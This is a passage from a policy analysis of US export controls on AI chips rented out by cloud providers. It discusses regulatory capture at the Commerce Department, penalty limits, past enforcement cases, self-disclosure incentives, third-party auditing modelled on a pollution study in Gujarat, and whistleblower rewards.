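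The arrangement is roundabout because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids BIS to charge for licenses. The government instead taxes the chips when they enter the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and could go straight to China, but the license conditions require a laboratory to test them first, which Pillsbury notes must happen in the United States. The testing serves security by confirming that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows. It also brings them into the country, where the tariff applies.

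If Nvidia sold 100,000 H200s to China at $30,000 each, the government's quarter of the sales would come to $750 million, more than three times BIS's annual budget. Refusing a sale would cost the government $7,500 a chip. The government also approves the sales, but it isn't subject to conflict-of-interest requirements like those that, according to Pillsbury, the laboratory has to meet.

I doubt the money alone decides many cases. $750 million is roughly 0.01% of annual federal spending, which is about $7 trillion. The tariff goes into general revenue, so a BIS officer who approves a license gains nothing personally. The political effect could be larger, because a president who has presented the payments as a good deal for taxpayers will find it awkward to stop the sales.

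The H200 decision comes closer to passing the test for capture than the American exemption does. Nvidia's chief executive argued publicly and in meetings with Trump for permission to sell to China, and BIS then replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. People disagree about whether the change was against the public interest. Tang and Tran write that the sales help China develop better frontier models by giving it chips it would not otherwise have. The administration's defenders reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. Anyone who accepts that reply will regard the decision as the result of successful persuasion rather than capture.

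The government also promotes the products it controls. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program to help American companies export complete AI systems, including chips, cloud services and models. Commerce therefore has to help these companies win foreign customers and, through BIS, stop some of the sales. Even the announcement of the November rule includes a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The two aims are often compatible, but an official who has promised a foreign government 50,000 chips has a reason to want BIS to find no problem with the buyer.

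Reported ties between officials' families and a foreign buyer create a more personal conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs both G42, the AI company in which Microsoft invested, and MGX, an investment firm. In May 2025 World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff, announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. About two weeks later, the administration agreed in outline to let the Emirates buy hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, shortly before Trump took office, an investment vehicle backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million.

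The White House said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there was no conflict of interest. Trump said he did not know about the stake and his sons handled the business. World Liberty said neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in the sale. The New York Times investigated the MGX transaction and the chip agreement together in September 2025 and reported no evidence that one was an explicit exchange for the other. The Biden administration had also approved some chips for the Emirates, so there were other reasons to approve the agreement.

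These ties fit the definition of capture poorly, because the buyer is a foreign customer rather than the industry BIS regulates, but they still matter for cloud providers. A compliance officer at an American company who is suspicious of an Emirati customer has to consider how the government will react to a report about a business partner of the president's family, and may conclude that it is safer not to file one.

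### HSBC's supervisor

In July 2012 a US Senate subcommittee published a report on money laundering at HSBC, a British bank. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank. Much of the report was about the OCC, the federal agency that supervised HSBC's American bank.

Over several years, OCC examiners raised more than 80 formal concerns about HSBC's controls against money laundering, and the same concerns kept recurring. But the OCC took no enforcement action over them until 2010, and it rejected its own staff's recommendations to order the bank to fix particularly serious failures. It became much tougher only after law enforcement agencies began investigating the bank.

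The subcommittee blamed the OCC's methods. The agency treated weak controls as a consumer protection matter instead of a threat to the bank's soundness, which made them seem less urgent. When a bank's program lacked a part the law required, the OCC usually told the bank to pay attention to the problem rather than citing it for a violation. The head of the OCC acknowledged at the hearing that the agency should have acted sooner.

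This looks like capture, but the subcommittee did not show that HSBC had caused the leniency. The OCC did have a financial reason to be accommodating. It is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and a dissatisfied bank can apply to become a state bank and pay a different regulator. HSBC's American bank had switched to OCC supervision in 2004, while under an order from its previous supervisors to improve its controls. That is suggestive, but an agency can also become too patient because its staff meet the same managers every month and keep hearing that improvements are coming.

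If Congress let BIS place examiners inside cloud providers, HSBC's history suggests that finding problems would be the easier part. Someone would also have to be required to act on the findings or explain in writing why they didn't.

### Europe's central authority

In the European Union, national governments supervised banks for money laundering even when the banks operated in several countries. In the case of Danske's Estonian branch, the Estonian supervisor could inspect the branch but had little power over the parent bank, while the Danish supervisor relied heavily on what Danske told it. Scandals at smaller banks in Latvia and Malta also raised the worry that a small country might be lenient with a bank that mattered to its economy.

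The EU's first attempt to hold the supervisors to account failed. The European Banking Authority investigated whether the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law in supervising Danske, and a panel proposed finding that they had. In April 2019 the authority's board rejected the proposal. The board consisted mainly of the heads of national supervisors, who had to judge two of their colleagues and might one day be investigated themselves.

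The EU then created a new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which began work in July 2025. From 2028 it is due to supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial companies directly. Its small executive board works for the authority full time and has a duty to act independently of national governments. National supervisors will continue to supervise the remaining companies and will lend staff to the teams that examine the 40. Direct supervision has not started, so nobody can yet say whether it will work better.

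### Moving supervision out of Commerce

Congress could similarly take AI chip controls away from the Commerce Department. It has separated promotion from regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take over regulation.

Making the export-control regulator a separate agency would remove one source of pressure, because the official who decides whether a Malaysian buyer is trustworthy would no longer work for a secretary whose success depends partly on export sales. The agency could also publish its own account of disagreements, which now usually stay inside the department unless someone leaks them, and request its own budget without competing against trade promotion.

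But a new agency would hire many of the same experts and buy its technical knowledge from the same companies. BIS has already lost experienced staff, and the move might cause more to leave. The OCC had no duty to promote exports, yet it was too patient with HSBC for years. An agency that regulates a single industry can also grow closer to it than one that regulates many, and critics have often said this happened at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

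Moving export controls from the Commerce Department to the Treasury would not address conflicts of interest at the top, because both secretaries answer to the same president. Congress could instead assign the controls to an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms, although presidents have increasingly dismissed such officials anyway. The Associated Press mentions Senate bills that would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China. Members of Congress don't work for the president, but many receive campaign money from people in the industry.

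The November 2026 rule was a small trial of taking rule-writing away from Commerce. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a stricter rule on remote access than BIS had produced in the three years since the gap became obvious, but they kept the exemption for American companies.

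## How penalties could change the incentives

In the earlier example, a provider would check its customers only if getting caught cost it more than $600 million. Congress limits how much a provider can be fined, whichever department runs the chip controls. The largest civil fine depends on the value of the transaction, and it is unclear what that value is when a company rents out chips.

### The legal maximum

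BIS can impose civil penalties itself after giving the company an opportunity for a hearing. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum fine for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (U.S. Code, *Penalties*). Inflation adjustments have raised the $300,000 to $374,474, according to BIS's *Penalties*. That figure did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown stopped publication of the price data needed for the adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains. For a large rental, the maximum fine is twice the transaction value.

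BIS can also revoke a company's licenses or deny its export privileges. A denial order bars the company from transactions subject to the export rules, and bars everyone else from dealing with it in those transactions. If BIS issued such an order against a Malaysian data center operator, Nvidia could no longer ship it chips. To stop an imminent or ongoing violation, BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company.

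A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was illegal. The export control law sets a maximum criminal fine of $1 million per violation, and individuals also face up to 20 years in prison. $1 million is a negligible amount for a hyperscaler, but another federal law allows a criminal fine of twice the gain from a crime, which can be far more. A convicted company also forfeits the gross proceeds of the violation and any property it used to commit it, and BIS can deny its export privileges for up to ten years.

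### What counts as the transaction

Suppose a provider illegally rents H100s to a restricted company for $150 million, at $2 an hour per chip, and makes a $50 million profit. The contract could cover about 2,850 chips for three years or 8,560 for one year.

BIS's settlement guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, state that when a company leases US-origin items, the transaction value is generally the value of the lease. If this applies to cloud computing, the transaction is worth $150 million and the maximum civil fine is $300 million.

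A provider's lawyers could dispute this. The customer never takes possession of the chips, and BIS has long described cloud computing as a service. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they may not be "US-origin" even though American export rules apply to them. Section 744.24 also requires a license for moving the chips or changing their use, not for the rental itself. The relevant value could therefore be the price of the chips, about $40,000 per chip including a share of the server.

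If the operator already owned the chips and only changed who used them, there might be no sale price. The guidelines then allow BIS to consider the chips' market value or the violator's economic benefit, which might mean only the profit.

| What BIS counts | Transaction value | Maximum civil fine |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's profit | $50 million | $100 million |
| The chips, in a three-year contract | $114 million | $228 million |
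| The rental contract | $150 million | $300 million |
| The chips, in a one-year contract | $342 million | $685 million |

Counting the price of the chips makes the maximum fine three times as high for the one-year contract as for the three-year contract, although both supply the same amount of computing for the same money. The contract's value is a better measure of what the restricted company received, and BIS could remove much of the doubt by stating in its guidelines that it will use this value for cloud rentals.

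BIS might also try to treat each chip's change of use as a separate violation. At $374,474 per violation, the maximum penalty for 2,850 chips would exceed $1 billion. But the guidelines indicate that in cases that settle early, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction, so counting violations by chip is more useful as a threat than as a way to set ordinary fines.

### Comparing the maximum with the example

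In the example, checking pays only if the expected fine, pF, exceeds m + c/q, which is $60 million. The table shows how the necessary fine, F, falls as p, the government's chance of catching a violation, rises.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed | Multiple of the $150 million contract |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.2 billion | 8 |
| 10% | $600 million | 4 |
| 20% | $300 million | 2 |
| 30% | $200 million | 1.3 |
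| 50% | $120 million | 0.8 |

If BIS can fine a provider up to twice the contract's value, even the maximum is too small unless the government catches more than a fifth of violations. More generally, if V is the value of the contract, the largest fine is 2V, so checking can pay only if

p > (m + c/q) / 2V.

The condition is harder to meet for smaller customers, because a check costs about the same whatever the size of the contract. For the earlier customer with 760 H100s, who brings in about $13 million of revenue and $3 million of profit, p would have to be about 50 percent. The government is probably also least likely to notice small customers.

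Congress is considering the ECRA Penalty Increase Act, which would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). For the $150 million contract, the maximum would be $600 million. If the government catches a tenth of violations, that is just enough to make checking as profitable for the provider as not checking. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, has argued that the current maximum is too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. A House committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025), but it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

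Doubling the chance of detection from 10 to 20 percent would have the same effect on this provider as doubling the maximum fine. It would also be less likely to make providers refuse small lawful customers, because the fine for each mistake would not have to rise.

A criminal case could cost the provider much more, because it might forfeit all $150 million of revenue from the contract as well as paying fines. But the calculation is about persuading providers to check, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that a provider acted willfully if it merely failed to do so.

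### What companies have paid

BIS has not yet announced a penalty under section 744.24. The nearest comparisons are companies that sold goods or software to restricted Chinese customers.

The largest of these sales were by Seagate, an American maker of hard drives. After BIS restricted sales to Huawei in August 2020, Seagate's only two competitors stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate announced that it would continue. It sold Huawei 7.4 million drives for about $1.1 billion and extended it more than $1 billion in credit. BIS fined Seagate $300 million, which it said was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit from the sales (BIS 2023). BIS let Seagate pay over five years, which reduced the present value of the fine to about $236 million at the 10 percent discount rate used earlier.

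A fine of twice the profit is enough to deter a company that is certain to be caught, and Seagate had announced its plans publicly. But a company that could hide the same sales and expected a one-in-ten chance of detection would gain about $5 in profit for every $1 it expected to pay in fines.

Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, supplied a Chinese military university through an alias. BIS (2025) valued the exports at $45.3 million and imposed a penalty of $95 million. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty. After the agencies credited some payments against each other, the penalties totaled just over $140 million, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The criminal fine appears to have been twice the value of the exports, less 20 percent for partial cooperation.

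Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, sent machines to South Korea for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS (2026) announced a penalty of $252 million, the legal maximum, on goods worth $126 million. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls a maximum penalty uncommon in a settlement. Applied Materials said the Justice Department had closed its own review.

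Bosch, a German manufacturer, sold phone sensors and software worth about $72 million to Huawei without a license between 2020 and 2024. It reported itself and agreed to a $36 million penalty, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer that also reported itself, was fined only $500,000 in 2024 over $17.1 million of chip wafers, according to Manufacturing Dive.

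The last column below applies each ratio to the $150 million contract and shows how often the government would have to catch violations for checking to make financial sense.

| Company | Sales | Total paid | Paid ÷ sales | Detection needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.105 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | Even 100% is too low |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 | Even 100% is too low |
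| Cadence, 2025 | $45.3 million | $140 million | 3.1 | 13% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | 20% |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 | 80% |

These cases are too few to establish a trend, and the companies behaved differently. But CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) also describes penalties as rising, while the government's training and outreach for exporters have slowed. Microsoft's 2023 settlement was about 27 percent of the sales involved, close to Seagate's percentage. A provider would have little financial reason to check its customers if it expected to be treated like Seagate, but might have enough reason if it expected to be treated like Cadence.

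### How a penalty can discourage a company from looking

In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued that punishing companies for their employees' crimes can make them monitor those employees less. An American company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, however hard it tried to prevent them. Monitoring deters some of these crimes, but it also produces evidence of the rest, which the government can use against the company.

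Suppose salespeople at a cloud provider with no monitoring program sign up ten restricted customers, and the government has a 10 percent chance of catching each violation. The provider would expect one fine. A monitoring program would prevent four of the ten violations, but its records would raise the government's chance of catching each of the other six to 25 percent, so the provider would expect 1.5 fines.

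This provider is better off without the program, even if the program is free. Larger fines make the program even worse for the provider. It adds $50 million to the provider's expected fines if each fine is $100 million, and $300 million if each is $600 million. A free program would benefit the provider if it prevented eight of the ten violations, because the provider would then expect only half a fine. Arlen argued only that strict liability can discourage monitoring.

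Her argument applies only partly to section 744.24, because a provider violates that rule only with knowledge. If it checks a customer, discovers a parent company in Shenzhen and stops the service immediately, it may not have broken the rule. But a check can also uncover what employees knew earlier. In the example of the engineer who noticed email addresses from Shenzhen, an internal review might find her message to her manager. Without the review, the government might never have been able to prove that the provider knew.

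*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), by Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, who developed the theory of gatekeeper liability, proposes a large penalty for violations. The government would reduce it if a company monitored its employees, reported violations and cooperated with investigators. A company that did all of this would still pay something, so it would have a reason to prevent violations and avoid very risky business.

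The reduction has to be large if the government is unlikely to find the violation by itself. Suppose that a company has discovered a violation and would pay R if it reported it. If it stays silent, it faces a penalty of F with probability p. Reporting is cheaper only if

R < pF.

If the government would catch 10 percent of unreported violations, the company needs a penalty discount of more than 90 percent to have a financial reason to report. A 50 percent discount is enough only if the government would catch more than half.

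### Testing BIS's self-disclosure policy

BIS's guidelines set a starting point for each fine that depends on whether the company reported itself and whether BIS considers the case egregious, meaning particularly serious. If BIS used the value of the $150 million contract, the starting points would be as follows.

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported itself | Up to $75 million | Up to $150 million |
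| BIS found out another way | Up to $150 million | Up to $300 million |

BIS then adjusts the amount for other factors, such as cooperation and harm to national security, without exceeding the legal maximum. Bosch's penalty of half its sales is the top of the range for a self-reported case that is not egregious.

By Arlen and Kraakman's standard, halving the starting point for the fine is not enough. In a non-egregious case, the provider could pay $75 million after reporting itself. If it stayed silent, with a 10 percent chance of being caught, its expected fine would be only $15 million.

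To discourage silence, BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) makes a company's deliberate decision not to report a significant violation a reason for a heavier penalty. Suppose this doubled the provider's fine to the legal maximum of $300 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection, its expected fine for silence would still be only $30 million, and reporting would be cheaper only if that chance exceeded 25 percent.

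This heavier penalty also applies only to companies that found a violation. A provider that never looked has not chosen to hide one, so the policy can make looking riskier, much as Arlen feared. But under the same guidelines, BIS also considers whether a company had an adequate compliance program and whether it arranged its business to avoid learning about violations, which gives providers a reason to look. The guidelines don't specify how much weight BIS gives these factors, so it is unclear how well they offset the problem.

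The same 2024 rule removed low caps on fines for non-egregious violations. Under the old guidelines, a company that reported such a violation involving a $100 million transaction could be fined at most $125,000. The cap made reporting very cheap but gave companies little reason to prevent violations. BIS also removed set percentage discounts, such as up to 25 percent for a first violation, because companies had come to assume they were entitled to them. The changes gave BIS more flexibility, but companies now have less idea what they would gain by reporting.

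The Justice Department offers a stronger reward in criminal cases. Under a March 2026 policy, it presumes that it will not prosecute a company that reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem (Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control*). Bosch was the first company to benefit, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. In October, Extreme Networks got the first "near-miss" settlement under the policy, after selling equipment to a blacklisted Russian weapons manufacturer (MLex's *Extreme Networks gets first US 'near-miss' deal in illicit Russia exports case*).

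Avoiding prosecution can make reporting worthwhile for a company with a lot to lose. If the provider with the $150 million contract were caught and punished in the same proportion as Cadence, it would pay about $464 million. Suppose it would also lose an average of $600 million in future profit from government contracts and new chips, as in the earlier example. At a 10 percent chance of detection, staying silent would then cost $106 million on average, compared with $75 million for reporting. (This assumes that reporting would not put the same contracts at risk.)

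A small operator with no government contracts would still do better to stay silent, since silence would have an expected cost of only $46 million. The larger provider would also do better to stay silent if BIS called the case egregious and fined it $150 million despite its report. The policy therefore seems weakest for small operators and for the most serious violations.

Companies seem to have responded to the changes BIS announced. BIS (2024) counted nearly 30 percent more reports of significant violations in the year after the announcement than in the year before. Some of the increase could be due to new export controls, which added rules that companies could violate. The count also doesn't show how many companies found violations and didn't report them.

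### Punishing the people responsible

A prison sentence punishes the person who approved the sale, rather than the shareholders who are mostly the ones hurt by a fine. It also threatens managers at a small operator that could never pay a $600 million fine. The export control law makes it illegal to "permit" or "approve" a violation as well as to carry one out, so a manager who willfully approved a restricted customer could be prosecuted even if someone else delivered the service.

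Prosecutors have charged individuals mainly in smuggling cases. Morrison Foerster reports that the defendants in one investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, included the chief executive of a Virginia technology company and the owner of a New York one. According to prosecutors, members of the smuggling network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips.

Individuals are harder to punish at a large company, where several people may each know part of what happened. Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the military university's name only in Chinese characters and to use its alias in English, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees involved in the sales earned commissions. The Justice Department's announcement of Cadence's guilty plea names no individual defendants. Staff in China may be beyond the reach of American courts, and managers in the United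 States can often argue that nobody told them.

Companies can also take back the pay of employees who caused a violation, which is called a clawback. From March 2023, the Justice Department's Criminal Division ran a pilot program that reduced a company's fine by the amount the company clawed back.

A clawback is a weak deterrent if it recovers only what the employee gained from the violation. The saleswoman in the earlier example earned a $1.5 million commission. If she has a 10 percent chance of having to return it, her expected loss is only $150,000, so she still gains by staying silent. At those odds, the penalty would have to exceed $15 million for her expected loss to be greater than her commission.

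Clawbacks should work better on senior executives. Suppose the same customer adds $100,000 to an executive's bonus, and the company can cancel her $20 million of shares if she ignored warning signs. A 10 percent chance of losing the shares is an expected loss of $2 million, so she has much more reason than the saleswoman to pay for customer checks.

The government has to verify that a company disciplines its staff as promised. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, promised to discipline dozens of employees when it settled with BIS in 2017 over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. BIS later found that ZTE had paid nearly all of those employees their full bonuses and lied about it.

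### Limits on growth and on holding chips abroad

Regulators sometimes stop a bank from growing until it fixes its problems, as the OCC did with TD. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth in 2018, after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and kept the cap for more than seven years.

BIS could achieve something similar by refusing a provider new chips for its foreign data centers while letting it use the ones it has. The profit assumed earlier for a customer renting 760 H100s works out to about $4,000 per chip per year. At that rate, a provider that had planned to install 50,000 more chips would lose roughly $200 million for each year of delay. Existing customers would keep their service, and the provider would have a strong reason to fix its customer checks quickly.

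The threat of a growth cap would be weakest when a provider has more chips than it can rent out, because it would not want to buy more. That is also when the provider has the most to gain from ignoring violations, so BIS would need to combine the cap with fines or restrictions on existing chips.

BIS can also require outside audits as part of a settlement. Seagate agreed to several years of audits, and Applied Materials agreed to audits and annual certifications to BIS. If an auditor made detection more likely, a smaller fine would be enough to make checking worthwhile. But these audits begin only after a company has been caught, so they cannot help find its first violation.

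Requiring cloud providers to certify facts about their customers could hold them to a stricter standard than knowledge. Under the export control law, a company that makes a statement to the Commerce Department about a license or other authorization must correct it in writing when it receives information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to a significant change. If BIS required providers to certify the headquarters and ultimate parent of each large customer before holding chips abroad, a provider could be punished for failing to act on a warning sign that a prudent person would have understood.

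A provider that broke the rules could also lose its permission to hold chips abroad. This would be a severe punishment for a small operator that relies on American chips, even if it couldn't pay a fine. An American company could lose its exemption from the five-country license requirement, putting it in the same position as its foreign competitors there. BIS's guidelines allow it to suspend licenses and license exceptions, but it is unclear whether that covers this exemption, which Morrison Foerster describes as an exclusion from the license requirement. BIS might instead impose a license requirement on the provider by letter, as it did in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of A100s and H100s to China.

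### Whether a provider can be too important to punish

A complete denial order against Amazon or Microsoft would disrupt hospitals, banks and government agencies, including the US military. The government would be very reluctant to issue one because it would be hurt almost as much as the provider. The companies know this, so they have little reason to fear such an order.

Large banks have benefited from similar reluctance. In December 2012, HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion over its money laundering failures, but the Justice Department deferred prosecution and later dropped the charges. A few months after the settlement, Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could damage the economy.

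ZTE is the clearest example from export controls of how hard it is to keep a severe penalty in force. After discovering that the company had lied about disciplining its employees, BIS activated a suspended denial order in April 2018, cutting ZTE off from the American parts it depended on. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, partly because of relations with China, and BIS lifted the order in July after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. The order lasted only about three months, even though ZTE was a foreign company with few defenders in Washington.

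A smaller penalty can deter a provider more than a larger one if the government is more likely to impose it. Suppose a complete ban would cost a provider $100 billion, but the provider sees only a 0.1 percent chance that the government would impose one after catching a violation. The expected cost of the ban is then $100 million. If suspending new chips for the provider's data centers in Southeast Asia would cost it $2 billion, and the provider sees a 30 percent chance of that penalty after a violation is caught, the expected cost is $600 million.

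BIS's guidelines already allow denial orders that cover only particular items, destinations or customers, and BIS can suspend all or part of an order on condition that the company complies. Seagate and Applied Materials have both received suspended denial orders, Seagate's for five years. A provider that illegally served a restricted company in Malaysia could lose access to new chips there for six months. If it did so again, BIS could extend the ban to neighboring countries and then require the provider to stop using some of the chips it already has.

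These steps would still harm people who had done nothing wrong. A Malaysian company that needed more computing power might have to wait or find another provider, and Malaysia's government would probably complain. If rival hyperscalers had spare chips, they could serve many of these customers. That would make a suspension easier to defend for the government imposing it and more painful for the provider. Both effects would be weaker when chips are scarce.

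A provider might also respond by moving restricted customers to data centers in the United States, where section 744.24 seems to have little effect. A regional suspension would then cost the provider less, and the customers would keep their computing power. To prevent this, BIS would need authority over remote access to American data centers.

Officials could still hesitate to suspend a politically important company. BIS could make such hesitation harder by writing the penalty steps into a provider's license in advance and requiring officials to publish their reasons whenever they decide not to apply one.

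## Checks that do not rely on the provider's word

The government could make existing fines more effective by catching more violations. It can't expect much help from a provider that avoids learning who its customers are, so it needs evidence from someone else, such as an outside auditor, an employee or a competitor. It could also collect and examine the provider's billing records.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

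Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, a court order there has required many polluting factories to hire a private firm to measure their emissions. The auditor visits three times a year and sends its report to the factory and the state pollution board. The rules look strict on paper. The board recertifies audit teams every two years, a firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that files a false report can lose its certificate.

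Even so, auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories paid 24,000 rupees on average, but proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors must therefore have been making up at least some of their readings.

The researchers worked with the pollution board and studied all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made four changes:

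- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool instead of letting the factory pay. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work and left a small profit.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of such a "backcheck" but not which factories the colleges would visit.
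- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some factories under the old system. At those factories, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the factory was within the legal limit, often by a small margin. Under the new system, the share was about 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one.

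Factories under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The pollution board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so these factories risked the worst punishment if auditors reported honestly.

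The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee does little if nobody checks the work, because the auditor can take both the fee and a bribe. Backchecks do less if the factory still chooses its auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

### Auditing cloud providers

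BIS could copy much of this. It could charge providers a fee for each chip they hold abroad, pool the money and assign auditors to examine a random sample of large customers. In the earlier example, a provider had 500 such customers and each check cost $200,000, so checking a tenth of them would cost $10 million. If the provider had 100,000 chips abroad, the fee would be $100 per chip per year. A chip rented at $2 an hour brings in about $17,500 a year.

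If the auditors recognized every restricted customer they examined, the chance of detection would rise from 10 to 19 percent, and the fine needed to make checking worthwhile would fall from $600 million to about $316 million. If they missed half, the chance would rise only to 14.5 percent. Finding a parent company in Shenzhen wouldn't show that the provider knew about it, so BIS might be unable to fine the provider for the earlier rental. But the provider would know from then on, and would need a license to keep renting to that customer above the threshold.

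Auditing a cloud provider is easier in one respect than auditing a factory's emissions, because the provider's billing records cover the whole year. A factory can run its filters on the day of the visit and switch them off afterward, but a provider would have to falsify its records systematically to hide a large rental.

Backchecks are much harder to copy. In Gujarat, the colleges could sample the same pipe as the auditor and measure what was in it. But a second auditor who searches the same company registers as the first will probably find the same false owner, and BIS would then pay both a bonus for accuracy. Such backchecks could catch an auditor who had skipped the work, but not one fooled by a good front company.

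BIS could instead test auditors and providers with customers whose real owners it already knows. It could set up a company in Singapore with a hidden parent in Shenzhen, have it apply for 800 H100s, and see whether the provider or the auditor discovers the parent. Duflo and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman's theoretical argument for this kind of test, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports the change. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested export controls in a similar way in 2009, when its investigators used a fake company to buy sensitive military and dual-use equipment from American suppliers, then mailed dummy versions abroad. A fake cloud customer would need an equally convincing history, and BIS would learn little if it reused a cover story.

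Random assignment also works better when there are many auditors. The Gujarat study used dozens of small firms, but few firms could audit a hyperscaler. The big accounting firms also sell consulting to technology companies, and an auditor that hopes to win a $20 million consulting contract from Microsoft has a reason to please it, whoever pays for the audit. BIS would have to bar auditors from consulting for the companies they audit for several years, and some firms might then turn down the audits to keep the consulting work.

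The pollution board could also punish the factories in its own state, whereas BIS's auditors would need permission to enter a data center in Malaysia. BIS could make access a condition of a license to receive chips, but many of American companies' shipments need no license because of the exemption for those companies.

### Paying for tips

Employees may know things that a provider's records don't show auditors, such as why a record is missing. For example, an engineer whose manager told her to stop looking into emails from Shenzhen has evidence of willful blindness that investigators would otherwise struggle to find.

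A provider's employees also have good reasons to stay silent. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

Some American agencies offer money to offset this risk. Under the anti-money-laundering program, a whistleblower whose tip leads to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects in penalties, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The money would come from a $300 million fund, according to Subject to Inquiry's *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026).

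If BIS ran a similar program and fined the engineer's employer $300 million, she would receive at least $30 million. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of an award. The smallest award would then be worth $3 million to her on average, or ten years' salary. But if the customer rented only 760 H100s for a year, the maximum fine would be about $27 million, and the smallest award would be worth $270,000 on average. Few people would risk a career for that, so rewards would probably expose mainly large violations. They would also do little to expose an operator too poor to pay its fine, because the whistleblower gets a share of only what the government collects.

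The anti-money-laundering program has produced very little so far. FinCEN, which runs it, told Congress in early 2024 that it had received more than 270 tips. It opened an online portal for tips only in February 2026 and proposed detailed rules that April. Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026) notes that the proposal came more than five years after Congress created the program. According to FinCEN's *Whistleblower Program*, the agency will start paying awards only once the rules are final.

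The program covers offenses such as money laundering and sanctions violations, but not export controls as such. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a separate whistleblower program at BIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 1 in April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), and the Senate passed its version unanimously in May (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). In June its House sponsor proposed adding it to the annual defense bill, but in early December congressional leaders chose three other chip bills to attach (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The whistleblower bill has broad support and could still pass by itself, but it will lapse if it hasn't passed by early January 2027.

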